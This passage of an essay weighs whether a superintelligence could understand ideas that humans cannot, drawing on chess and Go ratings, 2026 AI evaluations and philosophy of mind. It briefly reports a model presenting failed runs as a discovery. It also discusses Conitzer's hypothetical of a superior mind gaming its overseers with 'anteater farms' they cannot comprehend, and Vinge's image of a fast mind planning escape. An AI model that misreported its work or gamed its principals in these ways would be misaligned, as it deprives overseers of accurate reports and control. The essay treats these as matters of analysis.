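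Yudkowsky doesn't really believe that intelligence falls on a single line either, and uses the line as a simplification for lectures. The same essay on minds in general describes a vast space of possible designs in which humanity is a tiny dot and any two AIs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

Kelly's objection is a weaker case against the idea of a superintelligence than he supposed, but it raises a bigger problem for estimates of the gap. If one mind is better than another at every kind of thinking, it is ahead however we weigh the different kinds, so "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a system that fits the definition. Trade-offs do not rule out such a system, because it only has to be better than we are, not the best possible. But we can't say *how much* smarter it is without deciding how to weigh a large lead in algebra against a small one in judging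 character. The third premise compares two such distances, so it depends on that decision.

### Ratings in chess and Go

One way to make the question precise is to choose a skill for which a scale exists. Vinding chose chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results against each other. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker one's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

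where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 and an "Expert" at 2000 to 2199. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600.

Carlsen at his peak would therefore be 718 points below perfection. Dividing by 400 gives 1.795, and 10 to that power is about 62.4, so his expected score is 1/63.4, or about 1.6%. He could achieve that by drawing three games in a hundred and losing the rest. The same formula gives the other gaps:

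| Pairing | Gap in points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) against Carlsen (2882) | 2582 | about 1 point in 2.9 million games |
| Expert (2000) against Carlsen | 882 | 0.6% |
| Carlsen against a perfect player (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |

On this scale, the distance from beginner to champion is more than three and a half times the distance from champion to perfection. Yudkowsky's line suggests the reverse. Vinding also cites the history of computer chess as support. Programs could beat a novice in the 1950s, but they did not beat the world champion until 1997, four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power later.

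He presents chess as a single example that may not be typical, and there are several reasons to think it isn't. The figure of 3600 is also uncertain. Enthusiasts who test chess programs now rate Stockfish, a free one, above 3600, the estimated rating for perfect play. This may be because programs earn these ratings almost entirely against other programs, so that their scale has drifted away from the human one, or because the ceiling is higher than the estimate. Either way, the 718 points could be wrong by a good deal.

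A more basic problem is that a scale based on results is compressed at the top when the game is easy to draw, and that is where Vinding measures the room above Carlsen. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side errs, so a player who is good enough not to lose can hold even a perfect opponent. If a perfect player won one game in ten against a very strong program and drew the other nine, the program would score 45%. That corresponds to a gap of only 35 points, however much deeper the perfect player saw. In noughts and crosses, the extreme case, a careful eight-year-old never loses, so a superintelligence would have no rating advantage over the child.

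The board game Go is a useful comparison because its scoring rules make draws very rare. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind rated that version at 3,739 and a successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 the following year. With a gap of 1,446 points, the weaker side should win about one game in four thousand. Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero was from perfect play. DeepMind derived these ratings largely from games between its own programs, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, the room above the best human in Go seems to have been much larger than Vinding's figure for chess.

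Even skill at Go is not a single quantity. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program rated far above professional level. Based on that rating, the program should almost never have lost to him, but he used a strange encircling tactic that another program had discovered.

Chess also can't provide the comparison that the third premise needs. Chimpanzees can't play chess, so they have no rating, and we can compare the room above us only with the differences among humans. Ratings are also based on who wins, not on whether the loser could follow the winner's plan if someone explained it afterwards, which is what matters for the comprehension gap.

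Even a gap as small as Vinding's matters in a contest, because a competitor needs only enough of a lead to win reliably. Carlsen would be close to perfection by the standards of human chess, but he would still lose nearly every game to an opponent rated 700 points higher.

### Famous proofs and cluttered charts

We can use AI systems in 2026 to test the single line in fields beyond games. If the line described ability well, a system would pass the ordinary person, and then the genius, at about the same point in every subject.

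A single number for AI ability is now widely used, though Kelly said in 2017 that none existed. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is possible because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. But the points are a convention, like degrees on a thermometer, and neither chimpanzees nor people have scores on the index, so it can't be used to measure how far AI models are from either.

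The index also leaves out a lot about how well models do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did at tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Graders marked the output by hand against the standard Epoch sets for its employees, and in November none of the six met it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points less than Fable. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

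*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an earlier round in October gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the failures. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of the house style, drew a chart so crowded that it communicated little. Both models scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation, since the remaining third may be the hard part and a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

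In the same autumn, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 32% in December 2025 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by research mathematicians, and that the best score is now 100%. The best score on Epoch's chess puzzles is 83%. So one general model may solve research problems that no one had solved and still miss chess problems that a specialised program would solve instantly.

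For years, people who thought such results overrated favoured Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests he began, requires a system to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, and in it Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI compared this result with older models tested under less favourable conditions, and that the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Even so, we can no longer safely assume that machines do well only at tasks they have practised.

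A full score also can't measure the gap, because it shows that a system has reached the top of a test but not how far above it the system is. People can set harder questions only up to the point where they can still recognise a right answer.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls this uneven ability "Jagged AGI". He sets the bar for AGI at matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the newest models almost reach it, with important gaps that have become harder to describe now that simple errors are rarer. The unevenness may be temporary, since Fable rose from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's tasks between one version and the next. But it affects what the first superintelligence would be like. A system counts as superintelligent only when it is well ahead of the best people in nearly every field, including those where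 it improves slowest. By then its lead in other fields could be enormous. For example, it might understand office politics a little better than an experienced manager and be so far ahead in mathematics that no one could judge its lead.

### What more intelligence buys

Whether a lead keeps growing depends on how much each further improvement in thinking achieves. The chess figures suggest one kind of diminishing returns, in which each equal gain in strength required doubling the computing power. Computing power grew a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, as ratings rose about 2,000 points from novice to champion. That is about 100 points per doubling, or less if better programming explains part of the rise. Kelly quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about AI, making the similar point that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so the levels arrive one at a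 time.

Some tasks leave hardly any room for greater intelligence to help. Finding a number between one and a million with yes-or-no questions takes about twenty questions if you halve the range each time, and no intelligence can reliably do it in fewer. Weather forecasting leaves almost as little room. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raise a general version of this objection in their AI textbook, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also records it. They note that the theory of computation limits how efficiently any program can solve certain problems, which might prevent an intelligence explosion. The objection is not conclusive, because many of these limits are conjectures, and even a proved limit on solving every case of a problem exactly permits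 good solutions to most of the cases that come up.

Kelly calls the opposite error "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything already published, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The claim about physicists goes too far, since smarter ones might see something in old data that everyone has missed. But he is right that progress also takes experiments. This fits the pattern of 2026, when the most spectacular results came in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

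Diminishing returns on a task do not settle what happens when the task is improving AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as open. Suppose one round of improvement adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and the improved system carries out the next round. If each round adds 90% as much as the one before, the total approaches 100 points but never passes it, whereas at 110% it exceeds 11,000 after fifty rounds.

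Nobody can yet measure that percentage well enough to say whether it will be above or below 100, and it may change as the easy improvements run out, so the third premise can't be established in advance. In narrow fields, theory can show that there is almost no room above the human level, as in the guessing game, and an existing machine can show that there is at least as much room as it has used, as in Go. For science, strategy or persuasion, we have neither a known ceiling nor an agreed scale. Machines may come to stand as far above us in these fields as we stand above chimpanzees, or their lead may be much narrower, though even a narrow lead could be enough to win.

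## Could there be ideas that no unaided human can understand?

A machine could be far ahead of us in physics and still teach us what it had found, much as lecturers teach relativity to students who would never have discovered it. Nobody can teach relativity to a chimpanzee. Whether people would be in the student's position or the chimpanzee's depends partly on what there is to understand, and there are two main views on that. The threshold view is that a mind capable of abstract language and explanation can, given time and tools, understand anything that can be understood. On this view, humans are past the threshold, chimpanzees are not, and there is no second threshold. The ladder view is that there are levels of understanding above the human one, as inaccessible to us as science is to chimpanzees.

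"Unaided" here describes people with ordinary human brains and no implants or biological enhancement. They may use paper, libraries, colleagues and computers, since nobody does science without such aids, but they have to do the understanding themselves.

### Four ways to understand a result

If you add up the odd numbers in order, every running total is a square: 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. A person might be said to understand this in four different ways.

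She can verify it, which means establishing that it is correct without necessarily knowing why. A trustworthy program that checks proofs and answers yes would be enough. She can also follow each step of a proof. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

$$n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$$

so the pattern carries over from each case to the next. Many students agree to every line of this and still feel that the result came out of nowhere. What they lack is a grasp of why it holds, and a drawing can supply it. Arrange *n*² dots in a square. To make the next larger square you add a row along one side, a column along another and one dot in the corner, which takes exactly 2*n* + 1 dots. Finally, she might be able to discover the result, which is harder again, because plenty of people who see the point of the drawing immediately would never have thought of making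 it.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those factors, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand within an hour.

A chimpanzee looking at the dots achieves none of the four. People living alongside a superintelligence might lose only the ability to make discoveries first, or they might lose everything except verification. So there is no single answer to whether we could understand such a machine.

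### A fast dog and a farm of anteaters

Vinge distinguished two ways a machine's mind could surpass ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say exactly what kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

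Presumably it wouldn't, so speed cannot always make up for the wrong kind of mind, and the ladder view is at least coherent. But people who hold the threshold view give the same answer about the dog, because they think dogs lack the one thing that matters. The example is evidence about humans only if some possible mind exceeds ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's, which is the point in dispute.

Vinge also suspected that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. That may well be true of one immortal thinker, but science has never had to rely on one, because every generation supplies new people who haven't yet started repeating themselves.

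In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to describe being subordinate to a greater intelligence. A superintelligence would probably have options that no human had ever thought of. Nobody can give an example, because they would have to think of it first. Conitzer therefore supposes that ants had somehow managed to choose humans' goals, and he writes the humans' memoirs.

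In one memoir, the humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop them next to the ants and spear them. Some ants get eaten. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the nest but are forbidden to develop a drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans do, and decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

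Most cautionary tales about AI, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, describe mistakes that are obvious once somebody points them out, but Conitzer's ants never find out what happened to them. He chose ants because other writers use them, and he doesn't argue that the gap between us and machines would be like the gap between ants and us. To humans, the anteater farm isn't very strange. When the French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails in 1902, people started breeding rats. We already have the general idea of creating a problem in order to be paid for solving it, and could apply it to a superintelligence that did the same. Recognising a particular case would be harder, just as the officials in Hanoi understood bounties but still had to find the rat farms.

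Conitzer finds it implausible that there is not much further to go above the human level, partly because humans appeared so recently. That is a good reason to doubt that evolution has already produced nearly the best mind possible. It has little force against the threshold view, because having crossed one threshold recently doesn't make it more likely that there is another ahead.

### Mysteries and true theories that nobody can picture

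Philosophers defended a ladder view before many of them thought about machines. Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in 1989. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, under which a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to understanding it. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, and probably also to the answers to questions about free will and the self.

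McGinn saw nothing supernatural in these problems. He thought there was an ordinary scientific explanation of how brains produce experience, and that a mind built differently from ours might find it. He conjectured that our own minds fall short because we make sense of things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. This has worked very well for chemistry, but he held that no combination of brain parts will ever add up to a conscious state in that way. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he calls closure "a biological law", although he finds the suggested explanations for it unimpressive.

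In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues that human understanding must have limits, for what he considers the obvious reason that we are organisms. Rats never learn to run a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train, because they don't have the concept. Humans must have similar limits, so a problem can be a mystery to one species and not to another. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and in general "the endowment that yields scope also establishes limits".

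This argument is hard to deny for unaided brains. But Chomsky himself notes that we can sometimes duplicate the navigational feats of ants and bees with instruments, and people now fly across the Atlantic despite having no wings. A fixed endowment limits what an organism can do alone, but it is much less clear how far it limits what the organism can do with things it has built. Computers also pose a difficulty for the argument, because their circuits are fixed, yet an ordinary computer with enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run.

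Vlerick and Boudry also object to how McGinn reaches his conclusion that we can never *have* the true theory of consciousness. His evidence is that we cannot make intuitive sense of the problem and that every answer looks bizarre. They call the inability to produce a true theory representational closure, and the inability to grasp it intuitively psychological closure. Either can occur without the other. Someone can thoroughly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly has the Sun going round the Earth, and we might possess a true theory that makes no intuitive sense to us.

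Quantum mechanics may be such a theory. Physicists use it to calculate the electron's magnetism correctly to about ten significant figures. Conitzer cites it as a sign that human comprehension has limits, because a century of work has brought little progress towards a good intuitive understanding. He may be right about intuition, but on Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, the example also shows how much people can do with a theory they don't understand intuitively.

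Chomsky thinks physics has been in this condition since Newton. Galileo and his successors counted a phenomenon as understood when they could picture a mechanism of parts pushing on one another. Gravity works across empty space, with nothing pushing, and Newton himself considered this an absurdity that no competent thinker could accept. Later physicists did not find a mechanism. According to Chomsky, they lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible, and eventually forgot they had done so. Vlerick and Boudry hardly disagree with Chomsky about what happened, but he regards it as a permanent limit on human understanding, while they would say that we have had access to gravity all along.

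Intuition may also be less fixed than McGinn supposed. Boudry and Vlerick argue in a further paper that scientists extend their intuitive understanding by combining mental mechanisms in new ways, and they see no good reason to suspect a limit to how far this can go. Boudry (2023) distinguishes bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which rely on aids outside the head. He argues that because these aids can be combined endlessly, anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

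This is a fair challenge to put to McGinn, who named particular problems. It is weaker against the claim that *some* truths are out of reach, because an endless process need not reach everything. Someone who starts from zero and keeps adding two will produce infinitely many numbers but never an odd one. The threshold view, that we can understand everything understandable, needs at least as much proof.

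These philosophers were asking what people could find out for themselves. A superintelligence could give us theories that we would never have found, and some of them might be easy to understand once we had them. McGinn's definition does not distinguish this case from a dog's inability to understand electrons, although for people living under machines the difference would determine whether the machines could teach them or only look after them.

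David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the ladder view in his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* A single-celled paramecium has no notion of what a question is, let alone the answers to ours. Wolpert suggests that we may be missing something equally basic. All human mathematics and science, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols, and we can't tell whether reality has to be described that way or whether we are unable to describe it differently.

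Nobody can rule this out, but a superintelligence running on computer chips would face the same restriction, since everything it computed would also be a finite string of symbols. *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an email in which Damien Sullivan makes a related complaint about people who expect incomprehensible machines. They argue that a computer could think by relying on the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Then they assume that the resulting mind does something no such machine could do. If digital minds can reach levels of understanding above ours, they must differ from our minds in how much they can handle at once or how they organise it.

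### What a goldfish lacks

Vinge also compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies from 1998, Hanson answered that one mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can understand anything abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general, not on their positions in a ranking. Goldfish can't understand anything abstractly, but humans can, and they have several sciences that study minds. Hanson therefore saw little reason to think that the concepts needed to describe a superior mind could not be explained to us. He also argued that although an individual can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, and that groups already manage systems that none of their members understands.

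Hanson used the word "understand" in a weak sense. He said that even very stupid computer systems could understand nearly anything that people explained to them in sufficient detail, and that Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts and rules, needed less detail than most. Cyc could store a statement and draw conclusions from it, but few people would say that it grasped why anything was true. In this weak sense, we could probably understand whatever a superintelligence told us in words. Hanson went further in *Incomprehensible Minds*, writing that enough people with enough time could understand "just about anything important", though he admitted to having been "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation.

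Another participant in the email discussion, James Ganong, compared people thinking about posthuman minds to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that people could say nothing meaningful about such minds. Hanson (1998), in *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, drew the opposite lesson, because children work full-time at understanding the adult world and practically all of them succeed. This is a good answer to Ganong, but children succeed by growing into adults, with the same kind of brain as the people they were trying to understand. Gua, the chimpanzee raised alongside a human boy, had the same adults to study but did not come to understand them nearly as well.

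Vinding cites Hanson's reply to support his claim that a species can acquire abstract understanding only once. He argues that we can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could only improve the predictions slightly, and that nobody will ever again go from having no theory of evolution to having one.

The planets are a poor example. By 1900, astronomers' predictions were excellent except for a few small errors, including a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century (about an eightieth of a degree). Einstein's theory of gravity removed that error in 1915. The gain in accuracy was tiny, but the theory also led to the ideas of curved space, black holes and an expanding universe. If a superintelligence made the next correction of that size, the idea behind it could also be large.

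Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who discussed an example that sounds as incomprehensible as possible, a "Matrioshka brain" made by surrounding a star with computers. Naam pointed out that we can already use physics to work out how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star. Since its resources would be finite, game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that different patterns inside it would compete and some would become parasites. Naam thought the only real singularity in our history was the arrival of symbolic reasoning, because people before it could not have understood life today, whereas we can say a fair amount about the world ten million years from now.

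A chimpanzee can't say anything comparable about the forestry ministry, so the analogy fails here. But Naam describes constraints on the machine, and a person can know many of those without understanding what goes on inside it. Someone who can't read Hungarian can be sure that a Hungarian novel contains less than a few megabytes of text, that its author wanted readers, and that it competed with other novels for them, but still not know which characters die.

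Vinge moderated his own claim when questioned. In a reply reproduced by Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, he said only that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. That claim is compatible with Naam's calculations and no longer requires that humans understand as little as goldfish do.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has the most ambitious argument for the threshold view. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replied that this "cannot be so". Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the core of the reasoning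 in two sentences, which can be spelled out as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove those limits.

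The second step rests on a theorem from 1936. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a table of rules, and proved that one such machine, with the right table, can imitate all the others. He modelled these machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so the third step is also reasonable, at least for a person with enough paper.

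The problem is the fourth step, which goes from carrying out a computation to thinking the thought. A participant in the online discussion cites the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. A person who ran an AI's program by hand would be in the same position. Another participant says that with an endless notebook he could probably work out a certain astronomically large number, but this would have little to do with understanding it.

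The argument from universality also proves too much, because if universal computation were the threshold for understanding, chimpanzees might already be past it. Some universal Turing machines need only four internal states and six symbols, and so at most 24 rules. Chimpanzees in Kyoto learned to put nine numerals in order, and a patient trainer might conceivably teach one to change symbols on a strip of paper according to 24 rules. With enough paper and time, that chimpanzee could carry out any computation, including a simulation of a physicist thinking about quantum theory, without understanding quantum theory any better than before.

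Deutsch can avoid this problem because he thinks that what makes people special is their ability to create explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, rather than their ability to run programs. He claims the same ability for any artificial mind that really thinks. He believes that a being that can explain some things in this way can explain everything, and he calls such a being a universal explainer. No living ape qualifies as one. But Turing's theorem does not support this separate claim about explanation, and Deutsch presents parts of it as a guess. He allows that there could be levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, though he knows of no good argument for them.

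Deutsch also argues that calling part of the world qualitatively beyond our understanding amounts to calling it inexplicable, which he considers as arbitrary as explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone. That seems wrong as a reply to McGinn. Dogs' inability to understand electrons doesn't make electrons supernatural, and an explanation that only some minds can grasp is still an explanation. Deutsch's charge of arbitrariness is stronger, because someone who declares a problem beyond human understanding has usually noticed only that humans haven't solved it.

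Evidence about actual people doesn't settle the matter. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether his theory would be refuted if the many adults who fail at simple practical tasks could never explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, their difficulty must lie in what they have learned and not in the brain's hardware. He also believes that our ancestors could think as we do for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Both answers are consistent with his theory, but they make it hard to see what would count against it. They also make the theory less comforting, since universal explainers can apparently go without an explanation for longer than recorded history.

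A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* held much the same view. He thought that all undamaged human beings and other thinking creatures can comprehend the same things, and that what looks like a higher mind would differ from ours as a computer with more memory differs from one with less, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

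### A proof with a billion steps

Even if Deutsch is right that minds don't differ in kind, and only speed and memory separate us from a superintelligence, those differences can matter a great deal. A modern AI chip performs around a thousand trillion operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do what the chip does in one second. Deutsch replies that technology can equalise speed and memory. But if the faster hardware is outside the person's head, the hardware does the computing, and if it is inside, the person is no longer unaided.

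Reading is quicker than calculating, but a proof found by a machine could still be too long for one person to read. If it had a billion steps and you read one every second, it would take about 32 years without a break, or three and a half working lives at 2,000 hours a year. You could understand any step you chose to read, but you would never be able to follow the whole proof.

People can divide up the proof, and ten thousand readers would get through it in less than four working days. They can also write down intermediate results so that nobody has to remember them. Best of all, they can shorten the proof. Adding the first million odd numbers one at a time takes a million steps, but somebody who has seen the square of dots can just write down a trillion. Much of mathematics consists of finding ideas that shorten arguments in this way, and people might ask a machine that can find the long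 proof to look for a short one.

When the ten thousand readers divide the proof, they jointly check every step, but each sees only one part in ten thousand. Unless someone finds a summary that one person can grasp, they will have verified the result without any of them understanding why it holds. Hanson's point about groups obscures this drawback.

Some statements can be proved only at great length. Take any formula *f*(*n*) that we can calculate, however fast it grows. Some provable statements of *n* symbols have no proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer. If they all did, we could find out whether any given statement was provable by checking every string of symbols up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every statement in ordinary systems of logic.

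New concepts can make some extremely long proofs short enough to read. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a short, valid argument whose proof in the simplest standard logic would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof takes about a page in a slightly richer logic, which allows statements about properties as well as things. But the richer logic also has statements whose proofs are unmanageably long, and so does any system that replaces it.

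These results support the ladder view less than they seem to. A proof whose length exceeds the number of atoms in the universe is out of reach for a superintelligence too, and a truth that no mind can handle doesn't put one mind above another. To support the ladder view, a proof must be too long for people but short enough for machines. The range of such lengths is wide. A person reading for a whole career gets through roughly 300 million steps, and a computer that checks a billion steps a second gets through a hundred million times as many in a year. Nobody knows how many interesting truths have their shortest proofs in that range.

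### Explanations too large to hold

An explanation can be hard to understand because of its structure as well as its length. A long argument is easy to summarise if its structure is simple, but not if everything in it depends on everything else. Adults can hold about seven items in mind at once, and seven items have 21 pairs. An explanation in which 500 factors all affect one another has 124,750 pairs. At a minute each, a person could examine them all in about a year of full-time work, but by the end would have forgotten most of the early ones. If the factors fall into groups that hardly interact, she can learn one group at a time and then think of each as a single thing, as engineers do with an airliner. If they don't, she can only examine the explanation in pieces, while a mind that could hold all 500 factors at once would see the whole.

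This is probably the most credible form of the ladder view. On this view, humans can verify the result and follow any part of the reasoning, but they can't always grasp the whole. It requires nothing uncomputable and no mysterious new faculty. Chimpanzees are thought to hold about two items in memory where we hold seven, and they may fail to understand much of what we do for a similar reason. But because they also lack language, we can't tell how much the difference in memory contributes.

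A defender of the threshold view can reply that people can understand a subject without holding all of it in mind at once. Chemists learn a few principles that explain a great many facts, and a good teacher who knew the 500 factors might find principles behind them too. People have learned a good deal this way from chess programs that beat them. But some subjects may have no such principles for a teacher to find.

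A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* compares himself now with himself in kindergarten. As a child, he could have learned every symbol manipulation used in logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and he might not have noticed if he had forgotten a part. Adults who receive a superintelligence's reasons in simplified form would run some risk of the same thing. A summary of 500 factors that is simple enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of the connections, and the reader may have no way to tell whether a missing connection would have changed her mind.

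## Do people understand what machines that surpass them have produced?

Machines already surpass people in a few fields, so we can look at what people have learned from them. Players have had years to study the programs that beat them at chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The threshold view holds that a mind capable of language and explanation can understand anything that can be understood. If that is right, experts should be able to work out why those results are true. If there are levels of understanding above ours, experts might never understand some results. None of these systems is a superintelligence, so this is a weaker test than the one the chimpanzee analogy describes.

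### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it may use concepts that no human player knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and a search explores how play might continue. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for weighted sums that were consistently higher along the chosen line. They treated each such sum as a candidate concept, meaning a reason to prefer one plan to another. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

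Many candidate concepts were already familiar or fitted only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same sort. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

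Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters in words. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
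|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the fourth player solved only one more puzzle, and no comparison group tried the second set without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier.

The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakened Black's position, and in one continuation it made a queen sacrifice work, which justified a bishop move that looks wasted. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained how the pawn move had hurt Black.

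Other lessons failed, including one on valuing space and active pieces above material and the king's safety. A grandmaster who had found one move based on this concept before the lesson missed another afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more conventional one. Schut and colleagues suspect that habit got in the way, which would be a different problem from not understanding the idea.

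The researchers concluded that people can understand the knowledge that AlphaZero has and we lack. This holds for some of that knowledge at most, because they showed the grandmasters only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, which left out whatever was hardest to teach.

Evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. So the professionals learned a good deal from the programs, but we can't tell from their moves alone how much they understood, because a player can memorise a program's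 reply without knowing why it works.

### What a proof checker certifies

In chess, the grandmasters had to trust that AlphaZero's move was best, but in mathematics a proof can establish that a result is correct. Mathematicians now often check machines' proofs with a programming language called Lean. Someone writes the statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and results already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

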